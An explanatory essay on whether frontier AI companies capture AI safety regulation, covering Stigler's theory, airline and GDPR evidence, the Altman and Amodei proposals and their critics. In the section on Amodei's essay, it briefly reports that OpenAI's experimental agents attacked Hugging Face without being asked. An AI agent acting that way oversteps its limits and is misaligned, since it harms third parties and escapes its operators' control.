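# Regulatory capture and AI safety: do frontier AI companies dominate the debate?

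## What regulatory capture is and why AI safety is accused of it

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces policy that goes against the public interest. Economists, historians and political scientists developed the idea by studying railroads, airlines, trucking and banks. In the past few years, regulatory capture has become a common charge against AI safety, the research and policy effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of that effort concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

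The accusation of regulatory capture starts with the companies' role in safety research. Frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) employ many of the researchers who study how those models could go wrong. They also pay for outside research, publicise the results, and tell legislators which rules they would like for their own industry. People would question a similar arrangement in which oil companies ran a good part of climate science and sent Congress their ideas for emissions law.

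But critics disagree about what the companies want. The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws aimed at a particular new technology tend to entrench big established firms, because those firms end up shaping the rules. Third Bit's 2026 blog post *Regulatory Capture* raises the opposite worry, that the companies best able to advise governments about AI risk have the clearest interest in toothless regulation. Both cite the economist George Stigler.

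### Stigler's theory and the airlines

In 1971, many economists assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures on the public's behalf. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, published that year, proposed that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out, but nearly every later discussion of capture cites Stigler.

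Stigler's theory treats regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry can profit from that power in several ways. It can ask the state for a subsidy, or ask it to keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers), or fix prices. A subsidy attracts new companies that then claim a share of it, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. In current terms, incumbents (companies already established in a market) want barriers to entry, which are costs or rules that make it harder for new companies to compete with them.

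A democracy can go along with this because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. A voter who loses a few dollars a year to an import quota has little reason to find out about it, while the firms that gain millions have strong reason to organise, donate and lobby.

The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the US agency that controlled airline fares and routes from 1938 to 1978. The existing airlines welcomed it. One executive told Congress in 1938 that the airlines wanted protection from "destructive competition", according to a history of airline deregulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted the legislation. By the time of Stigler's article, the board had never allowed a new trunk airline (a carrier on the main national routes) to start up. William Jordan (1975)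 estimated in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* that the protected airlines could charge fares as much as 50 to 100 per cent higher than they would have been without the board.

Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the US government deregulated airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which incumbents acquire regulation and keep it. Carrigan and Coglianese add that the same period brought many environmental and consumer rules that industry had fought. They also doubt his statistics. Stigler found that states with longer railroad hauls allowed heavier trucks. He attributed this to the railroads' influence, because trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances and so railroads with long hauls had less to fear from them. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and so less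 danger from heavy trucks.

Sam Peltzman put Stigler's theory into mathematical form in 1976 and arrived at a milder version. In his model, a regulator seeks political support from consumers as well as industry, so no single group gets everything it wants. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples of regulation that may do good on balance but hurt small firms more than large ones. Drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which a big firm can afford much more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Similarly, an AI safety rule may still be a good one even if it burdens start-ups more than OpenAI.

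### Capture by weak rules

Stigler's theory concerns regulation that an industry wants. Most industries usually want less regulation, and later scholars widened the theory to cover this. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models in which firms influence regulators through the prospect of jobs, the information they supply, or outright pressure. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, gave the name "corrosive capture" to cases where firms get weaker rules or enforcement than the public interest calls for. They thought that much, if not most, discussion of capture in recent decades had been about this kind.

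One route to corrosive capture is preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss list these rulings among the plausible cases of corrosive capture.

Banking also suggests that capture can take little money. *Bank Lobbying*, a 2019 International Monetary Fund working paper by Igan and Lambert, puts US banks' spending on lobbying at $1.2 billion from 1998 to 2016. Individual banks spend little relative to their revenues. Citigroup spent $5.47 million on lobbying in 2016, when its revenues were $17 billion in the last quarter alone. Igan and Lambert suggest that banks need not spend more because the public is largely unorganised and one well-placed piece of information can be enough. They conclude that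 the evidence is consistent with capture that reduced support for tight rules and enforcement before the 2008 crisis. This doesn't prove that capture occurred, but it does make a small lobbying budget poor evidence that an industry has little influence.

Companies can also influence regulators without exchanging favours. Regulators who work closely with people in an industry may come to share their assumptions, which scholars call cultural capture. According to a reply to Stigler in ProMarket, published for the fiftieth anniversary of his article, it nearly always matters whether regulators think a rule will do good, so one should ask what information reaches them and why they trust it. For AI, cultural capture seems to merit more attention than campaign donations, because the companies hold so much of the technical knowledge.

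### What counts as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and also reduced this literature to a two-part test. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have caused it. They observe that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" only in Stigler's sense, of incumbents backing strict rules to keep rivals out. The test also covers weak rules, missing rules and lax enforcement.

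Suppose an AI company persuades a state legislature to make developers report serious accidents, and the reports help the state prevent more accidents. The company influenced the law, perhaps decisively, and may have benefited from it. This is not capture, because the public gained. Wei and colleagues go further and call some industry participation desirable, since regulators need the expertise.

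Regulation can fail without any industry influence. US regulators required catalytic converters on cars to cut emissions, but the converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more. Some drivers used leaded petrol to save money, which ruined the converters and caused more pollution than if the government had asked for slight changes to engines instead. This was a policy failure, but calling it capture would require evidence that a company had pushed for the rule.

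Real cases are rarely so clear, and scholars have been quick to suspect capture where the evidence is incomplete. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the limit as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss object that the rule may have survived because of inertia, the difficulty of changing American policy, or public support. People are tempted to make the same inference as Viscusi whenever an AI company endorses a rule that it already meets.

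Carpenter and Moss therefore require more evidence than a motive and a beneficiary. Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest was, in terms an opponent could dispute, then show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry, and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of that shift. They think the CAB comes closest of any American case to meeting this standard, but they consider the proof of industry's causal role incomplete even there.

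That is a very high standard. They admit that it may lead them to miss real capture, and companies don't usually write down that they intend to harm the public. Even the evidence from forty years of airline regulation doesn't quite meet that standard, so nobody should expect conclusive proof about AI laws that are a few years old, but the charge can still deserve an answer without it.

The public interest is the harder half to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggested measuring it by the statutes that elected governments have passed, so that capture means bending policy away from the law's purpose. This works for an agency that ignores its mandate, but much less well for AI, where people are still fighting over what the first statutes should contain. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and someone who expects it to be an ordinary technology will disagree about whether the same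 licensing law serves the public interest.

A rule can be worth keeping even when capture is proven. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced outright, from weak capture, where industry has made the rule worse but the public still benefits from it. They suspect weak capture is fairly common.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

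In the examples so far, only companies have asked for regulation. In AI safety, many of the people who ask for it plainly believe in it, and some have no stake in any AI company. The economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation for how such people end up on the same side as profit-seekers.

Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in 1976, and expected industry to oppose the costly ones. Instead, some industry representatives feared he might get rid of those regulations. In 1983, *Bootleggers and Baptists* compared the situation to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also liked the laws because they shut down the competition for one day a week.

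The two groups need not know of each other. The Baptists supply a public argument that politicians can repeat, and the bootleggers supply money. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle stressed that the profit-seekers care about the details. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking, which a Baptist might like even better, would ruin him. Yandle's favourite modern case was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, whether it burned dirty coal or clean. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern high-sulphur coal interests, since a plant that had to pay for a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west.

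In AI, the Baptists are people who fear disaster, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from the rules those people want. The comparison is useful mostly because it directs attention to a rule's details: who must comply, above what size, at what cost, and whether existing firms are exempt. It is weaker as an argument against a rule, because Sunday closing can be wise even if bootleggers like it. The two roles can also overlap, since an engineer at an AI company can sincerely fear the technology and own shares in the company.

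### Who takes part in the AI safety debate

The AI industry includes more than the frontier developers. Wei and colleagues also count businesses that deploy AI, cloud providers, suppliers of tools and hardware, and trade associations. These groups have different interests, and so do developers. A company that sells access to a closed model and one that gives away an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may take opposite sides on the same bill. Some of the loudest accusations of capture come from inside the industry, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations serve their own interests.

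Many nonprofits that research AI risk, test models or campaign for laws have relied on donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. The movement has paid for much of the AI safety work done outside companies. Its biggest funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. This isn't company money, but critics question how separate these donors are from the companies.

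Universities contribute research and expert witnesses, but some of their laboratories depend on companies for funding, computing power or access to models. This dependence can lead to academic capture, in which industry influences researchers or think tanks, who in turn influence policymakers. Governments have set up technical bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partly so that officials do not have to rely on companies' claims about what a model can do. Civil society groups, such as consumer advocates, digital-rights organisations and unions, often care more about surveillance, discrimination or jobs than about human extinction. Some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction that benefits the companies.

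### Three different claims

People who say that AI safety "is captured" may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

Critics may mean that companies dominate the conversation. One can try to measure this by counting how much of the research companies publish or fund, how often journalists quote them, and how many meetings they get with policymakers. A large enough share of these could give companies agenda-setting power, which is influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss at all, but it would not show that any law came out differently.

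They may mean that the accusation of capture is believable. The companies' motive and means, along with similar conduct in other industries, are enough to make it so. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him.

Critics may instead mean that capture has happened. They then need to identify a particular policy, explain how it hurts the public, and give evidence that companies brought it about. Proving either of the other claims isn't enough. A company's visibility doesn't show how much it influences policy, since it could dominate public discussion of safety and still lose every vote in the legislature, or say nothing in public and get a clause changed in a private meeting.

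## The charge that safety rules would shield leading companies from competitors

The most familiar accusation of capture against AI safety is that frontier AI companies ask for strict safety rules because those rules would hurt their rivals more than themselves. This closely follows Stigler's theory of regulation. The accusation became common in 2023, when the head of OpenAI asked Congress to license advanced AI, and again in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic asked for regulation to slow development at all frontier companies.

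### From licences to a "DMV for AI"

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider licensing and testing for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When senators asked for specifics, he said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). But Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

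Critics soon argued that licensing would protect leading AI companies from competitors. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said that licensing "would crush innovation". SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture, and predicted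 that a few companies would control AI if their lobbying succeeded.

Andreessen later said that Biden administration officials had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he shouldn't fund AI start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats the account as a warning about today's proposals. But the account is one man's paraphrase of private meetings, and even if it is accurate, it shows only what some officials wanted, not whether any AI company had asked them for it.

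By 2025 Anthropic had become the main target. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on a podcast in May that losing control of a superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but he complained that Anthropic exaggerated them for a purpose. On 14 October, after the company's co-founder Jack Clark wrote of AI as a "real and mysterious creature", Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to automate much of a cyberattack. When a US senator expressed alarm, LeCun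 told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him and hoped to regulate open-source models out of existence.

Clark replied to Sacks that conversations with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, including on the importance of a federal standard, Gizmodo reported. Amodei published a statement on the company's support for a national standard and its work with the administration, which Nextgov covered in *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the journalist Reed Albergotti concluded that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern and called the opposite view convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors. He is probably right, but a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also hurts its rivals.

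By August 2026, the argument had turned to specific proposals. Hassabis had suggested a body like FINRA, the private organisation through which American stockbrokers police themselves, and Amodei supported the idea. Sacks called the self-policing part "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve models before release. He called the agency a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him at length, including his prediction that such an agency would hand the race to China and "become pure regulatory capture".

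### Amodei asks for a slower frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's experimental agents had, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He feared that a more capable group with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

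Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. Amodei thinks regulating all US frontier companies would work best because it would bind even those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes that passage against him.

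Agreeing on limits could violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire to restrain trade. A pact between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like that, a problem Felstead had raised in June about an earlier Anthropic proposal (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Amodei therefore asked the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions" and to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed variations on the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

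Sacks answered the next day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) prints most of the post, including the line "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He argued that the two companies already had selfish reasons to be cautious, since customers dislike unpredictable models and courts could make a company pay for a cyberattack by its product. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework anyway, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, because of its connections to Anthropic.

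A second column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), extends the point about courts into what may be the best argument on this side. Amodei's essay asks for transparency and outside audits but doesn't mention product liability. An audit costs a start-up about as much as it costs Anthropic, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would fall mostly on companies whose products do a lot of harm. The column suggests that Anthropic chose the way of making AI safer that was cheaper for itself. This is better evidence of motive than a company's support for regulation alone. There is still a possible innocent explanation for leaving out liability, because it pays people after an accident and Amodei is worried about accidents too large for anyone to pay for.

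As an alternative, Sacks told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it", but such an agreement between the two dominant companies might be illegal. Either could slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers to the other. An honest executive therefore has a reason to ask for a waiver, although a dishonest one would ask for it too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they too think that safety talks can go ahead under the right structure.

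President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites Stigler's 1971 article in reply. The suspicion spread well beyond American conservatives. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". Karpf, who wants AI regulated, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone.

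The American Conservative argues that a slower race would be profitable for AI companies. Each company spends enormous sums on training because its rivals do, and an agreement would let all of them cut back without fear of losing their place. The magazine compares this with a plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric during the Depression, for trade associations that would keep prices up. The plan would have covered only firms with at least 50 employees. A cartel of large firms doesn't need to bind small ones if the small ones can't grow, so the exemptions for small firms that people often cite don't prove that a rule is harmless to competition.

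AI companies' smaller rivals can grow quickly, however, and a cartel that held back its own products while others kept improving theirs would soon lose its lead. In a post on X in August, Amodei said that his preferred version of pacing would restrain the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", and that this would hurt Anthropic's business. But in the same post he supported government testing of open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. A challenger would then become subject to the rules at about the time it became a serious competitor. This may be sensible policy, since a model that can help to make a bioweapon is just as dangerous if another company built one first. But a company that wanted protection would ask for the same thing, so the details of testing matter more to the accusation than Amodei's general intentions.

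### How a safety rule could keep rivals out

The simplest way a safety rule can protect incumbents is by imposing a fixed cost. Writing a safety framework, running tests and hiring an auditor cost roughly the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a company with more sales spends less per sale on compliance.

If a rule cost every AI company $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on compliance. A company with $20 million in revenue would spend 25 per cent, probably more than its entire profit. As a share of revenue, the cost to the smaller company would be 500 times as large.

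Now suppose that legislators exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, a figure that appears in California's SB 53.

| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The start-up now pays nothing, so most of the barrier has gone and the rule gives it a slight advantage over both larger companies. A firm at the $500 million threshold pays 1 per cent of its revenue, which is still 20 times the proportion that the biggest firm pays. It might try to stay just under the threshold to avoid the bill, but few companies would give up growth to save 1 per cent.

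That result depends on the exemption being based on revenue. If the rule instead applied to any model that cost more than $100 million to train, a start-up with $20 million in sales and enough investment to train one would again face a burden of 25 per cent of revenue. Townhall warns that a federal approval process "keyed to model size" would let Anthropic through and stop start-ups. Most start-ups don't train models that large and would never have to apply. The process would affect the rare start-up that tries to build its own frontier model, which is presumably the kind that worries Anthropic most.

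Licences add delay, which the example leaves out. While officials examine its next model, an established company can keep selling the current one. A start-up waiting for approval of its first product has to pay salaries before it has anything to sell. Sacks was making this point with his joke about queues. An agency with the power to refuse licences can also go decades without letting in a major competitor, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. A revenue threshold doesn't help a company that needs permission to grow past it.

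Limits on open-weight models could do the most damage to competition, and a law could impose them by accident. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer who has published the weights has no such control over copies that other people have downloaded. If a law required every developer to be able to shut its model down, a closed company might comply by hiring a few engineers, but an open-weight developer would have to stop publishing weights. Open-weight models also limit what closed companies can charge, because a customer who dislikes the price can run a free model instead. Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a rule that delayed only open models by another six months would extend the lead to about ten months, giving closed companies more room to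 raise prices.

### Evidence from other regulation

The best-known test of the fixed-cost argument in a digital market is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and covers small firms as well as large ones.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the GDPR's effect on competition in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They recorded which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. One week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market's relative concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. A law can strengthen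 incumbents even when they dislike it, and nobody suggests that Google and Facebook wrote the GDPR to achieve this result.

Most of the 17 per cent change had disappeared within months, by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Anyone who cites the figure should mention this decline.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a bigger and more worrying effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The law led about a third of available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Because almost any app might have European users, the study relies heavily on the timing of these changes to link them to the law. It also doesn't measure how much the reduction in privacy risk was worth. But a halving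 of entry is hard to dismiss, and a count of bankruptcies would miss products that were never launched.

These studies apply to rules that cover nearly everybody. They are much less relevant to a rule that covers five or ten AI companies, because exempt start-ups have no compliance costs. Broader evidence on regulation is mixed too. In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok examined whether federal rules explained the long fall in the rate at which Americans start businesses. They used software to count restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and matched the rules to industries. The more regulated industries did not show a larger decline. Whether regulation helps incumbents therefore depends on whom a rule covers and what it makes them do.

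### Is AI especially easy to capture?

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that capture is more likely in high-tech industries because they innovate rapidly, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Dickinson relies on the paper for this explanation.

Each fits the older theory. Rapid innovation makes rules outdated, so officials must keep revising them, and every revision is another chance to lobby. Because of the knowledge gap, officials may have to ask the company that built a new model what the model can do. When only a handful of firms expect to share an enormous market, each has an especially strong reason to pay for lobbying.

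This makes capture more likely but doesn't show whether it would lead to stricter or looser rules. A company that knows more than its regulator can exaggerate a danger to get a licensing system, or play the danger down to avoid one. Nor does the argument imply that AI should go unregulated. Dickinson, who is wary of laws aimed at new technologies, grants that not all regulation is futile or malign. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) even lists the threat of capture among the reasons to consider regulating before large companies have locked in their position and gained more influence.

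*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly for fear of capture, yet it finds the technology industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Altman's request for licences is a prominent exception. The paper expects pressure from other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers. If a medical association persuaded an AI agency to ban diagnosis by chatbot, that would also be regulatory capture.

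### The accusers' interests, and the cost of entry

Many of the people who accuse AI companies of seeking protection have a financial interest in opposing the rules. When LeCun made the accusation, he worked for Meta, which had built its AI strategy around giving models away. By late 2025 he was preparing to leave and start his own company. Ng invests in AI start-ups through his AI Fund. Andreessen's firm backed Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, although it had also bought shares in OpenAI and so stood to gain either way. Sacks came to the White House from his own venture capital firm, and *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still held stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. He rejected the report's suggestion that he was using his position for profit.

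A financial interest doesn't make these critics wrong, and an investor in start-ups may well be the first to notice that a rule would put start-ups out of business. But if Amodei's financial interest is a reason to read his proposals closely, theirs is a reason to read their objections just as closely. Defeating a safety rule also wouldn't necessarily help small companies. Townhall names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose from Anthropic's proposals, and reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit in the previous year. Karpf is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since he supports regulating the industry while criticising Amodei's role.

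Another reply is that rules can reduce competition but may still be worth having. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety and labour laws. He concedes that big chains probably find those laws easier to follow, but argues that diners are better off with them. The comparison favours his argument, because opening a restaurant costs much less than developing a frontier model.

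The cost of training may protect leading companies from competitors more than any safety rule does. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Spending $5 million on compliance would add half of one per cent to a $1 billion training run. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a booming market for AI applications that rests on technology from "a small oligopoly", and argues that rules set in advance would restrain that oligopoly better than later antitrust cases. Amodei similarly argues in his own defence that AI concentrates power because of the computing it needs, regardless of the law.

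Computing costs alone don't keep every competitor out, though. Open-weight developers are four months behind the leading companies, and most of them have stayed that close without matching the leaders' spending. They are the competitors that a badly written safety law could remove, and a revenue exemption wouldn't necessarily protect them, since several belong to companies as large as Meta and Alibaba.

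## The charge that companies use safety talk to keep regulation weak

Other critics accuse AI companies of wanting weak rules. They say executives talk about extinction, or about technical dangers, because this draws lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. On this account, the companies then promise to handle the future dangers themselves, and lawmakers never pass binding rules. If this worked, it would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

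### From Bletchley Park to the slowdown proposals

One early target was the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that the summit reflected it. She added that calling for regulation wasn't enough, because if the industry set the tone, the rules would entrench its interests. Her claim is about agenda-setting rather than captured policy, since the summit passed no laws.

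AI Now Institute later made the accusation more specific in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed research and testing agreements with the US government's AI Safety Institute. AI Now treats these agreements as proof that officials had deferred to industry expertise. It contrasts them with the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers and that large parts of the technology industry opposed. The contrast implies that companies cooperate on safety as long as they can stop at any time.

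Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how companies could use safety research to keep regulation weak even if the research is good. They start from Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks such as Napster, whose designers wrote software that made copyright law harder to apply. AI companies can also use technology to avoid existing laws. For example, a developer that trains its model on synthetic data (computer-generated data, often from another AI model) can argue that privacy and copyright rules don't apply. Companies can also use technology to influence laws that don't exist yet, and Yew and Judge discuss AI safety as an example of this.

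Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of "if-then commitments", which promise extra safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable. The companies describe the tests as rigorous when they present these frameworks, but call the same science "nascent" when legislators propose binding duties. Amodei wrote in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and companies then pay for more research on evaluations, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific and a law look less necessary. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire runs out of fuel.

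Critics also cite as a precedent the voluntary principles for "ethical AI" that technology companies promoted after a string of scandals in 2018. The scholar Rodrigo Ochigame has described this as an attempt to head off strict rules.

The two descriptions of evaluations may both be honest. A test may be good enough to justify caution at a company and still too crude for a court to base a fine on. Yew and Judge claim only that the techniques can serve this purpose, not that they fail or that companies adopted them in bad faith. Their argument is more persuasive about how little the voluntary system demanded. Anthropic said in 2023 that its framework would not "alter current uses of Claude", and Britain's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its test results or say whether a company acted on them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a system does more than reassure them.

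The charge came back in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman called for slower and better-supervised development of frontier AI. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were once again discussing existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI, which armed forces already use to kill people. Conrad Stosz, who once led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complained in the same report, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the center. He said they wanted to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors.

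Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, made a similar accusation even though he fears that AI could kill everyone. He thinks the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" to do something about the danger.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Amodei had also just asked governments to make outside evaluators compulsory for his competitors, which suggests he wasn't trying to avoid all binding rules. But this doesn't answer Shoker's criticism, because a rule about testing frontier models wouldn't affect weapons already in use.

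### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Companies exert much of their influence in private. Wei and colleagues therefore held their 17 interviews with people in a position to see it: two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and ten participants from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The researchers found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals from acquaintances, and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

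Kevin Wei conducted all the interviews online in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add others, and said which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two of the researchers drew up a list of codes, and the other two independently applied it to the anonymised transcripts. The first pair settled the few disagreements.

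| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management (choosing what to disclose) | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it. One said that AI developers had no reason to keep competitors out before their products succeeded commercially. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public.

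A former congressional staffer suggested a motive that combines the two accusations. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it has no new costs while its competitors have to spend heavily to catch up.

Most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. This finding offers limited reassurance, because companies had very little to capture in early 2024, when the United States, Britain and the EU were not enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the rules are still under debate.

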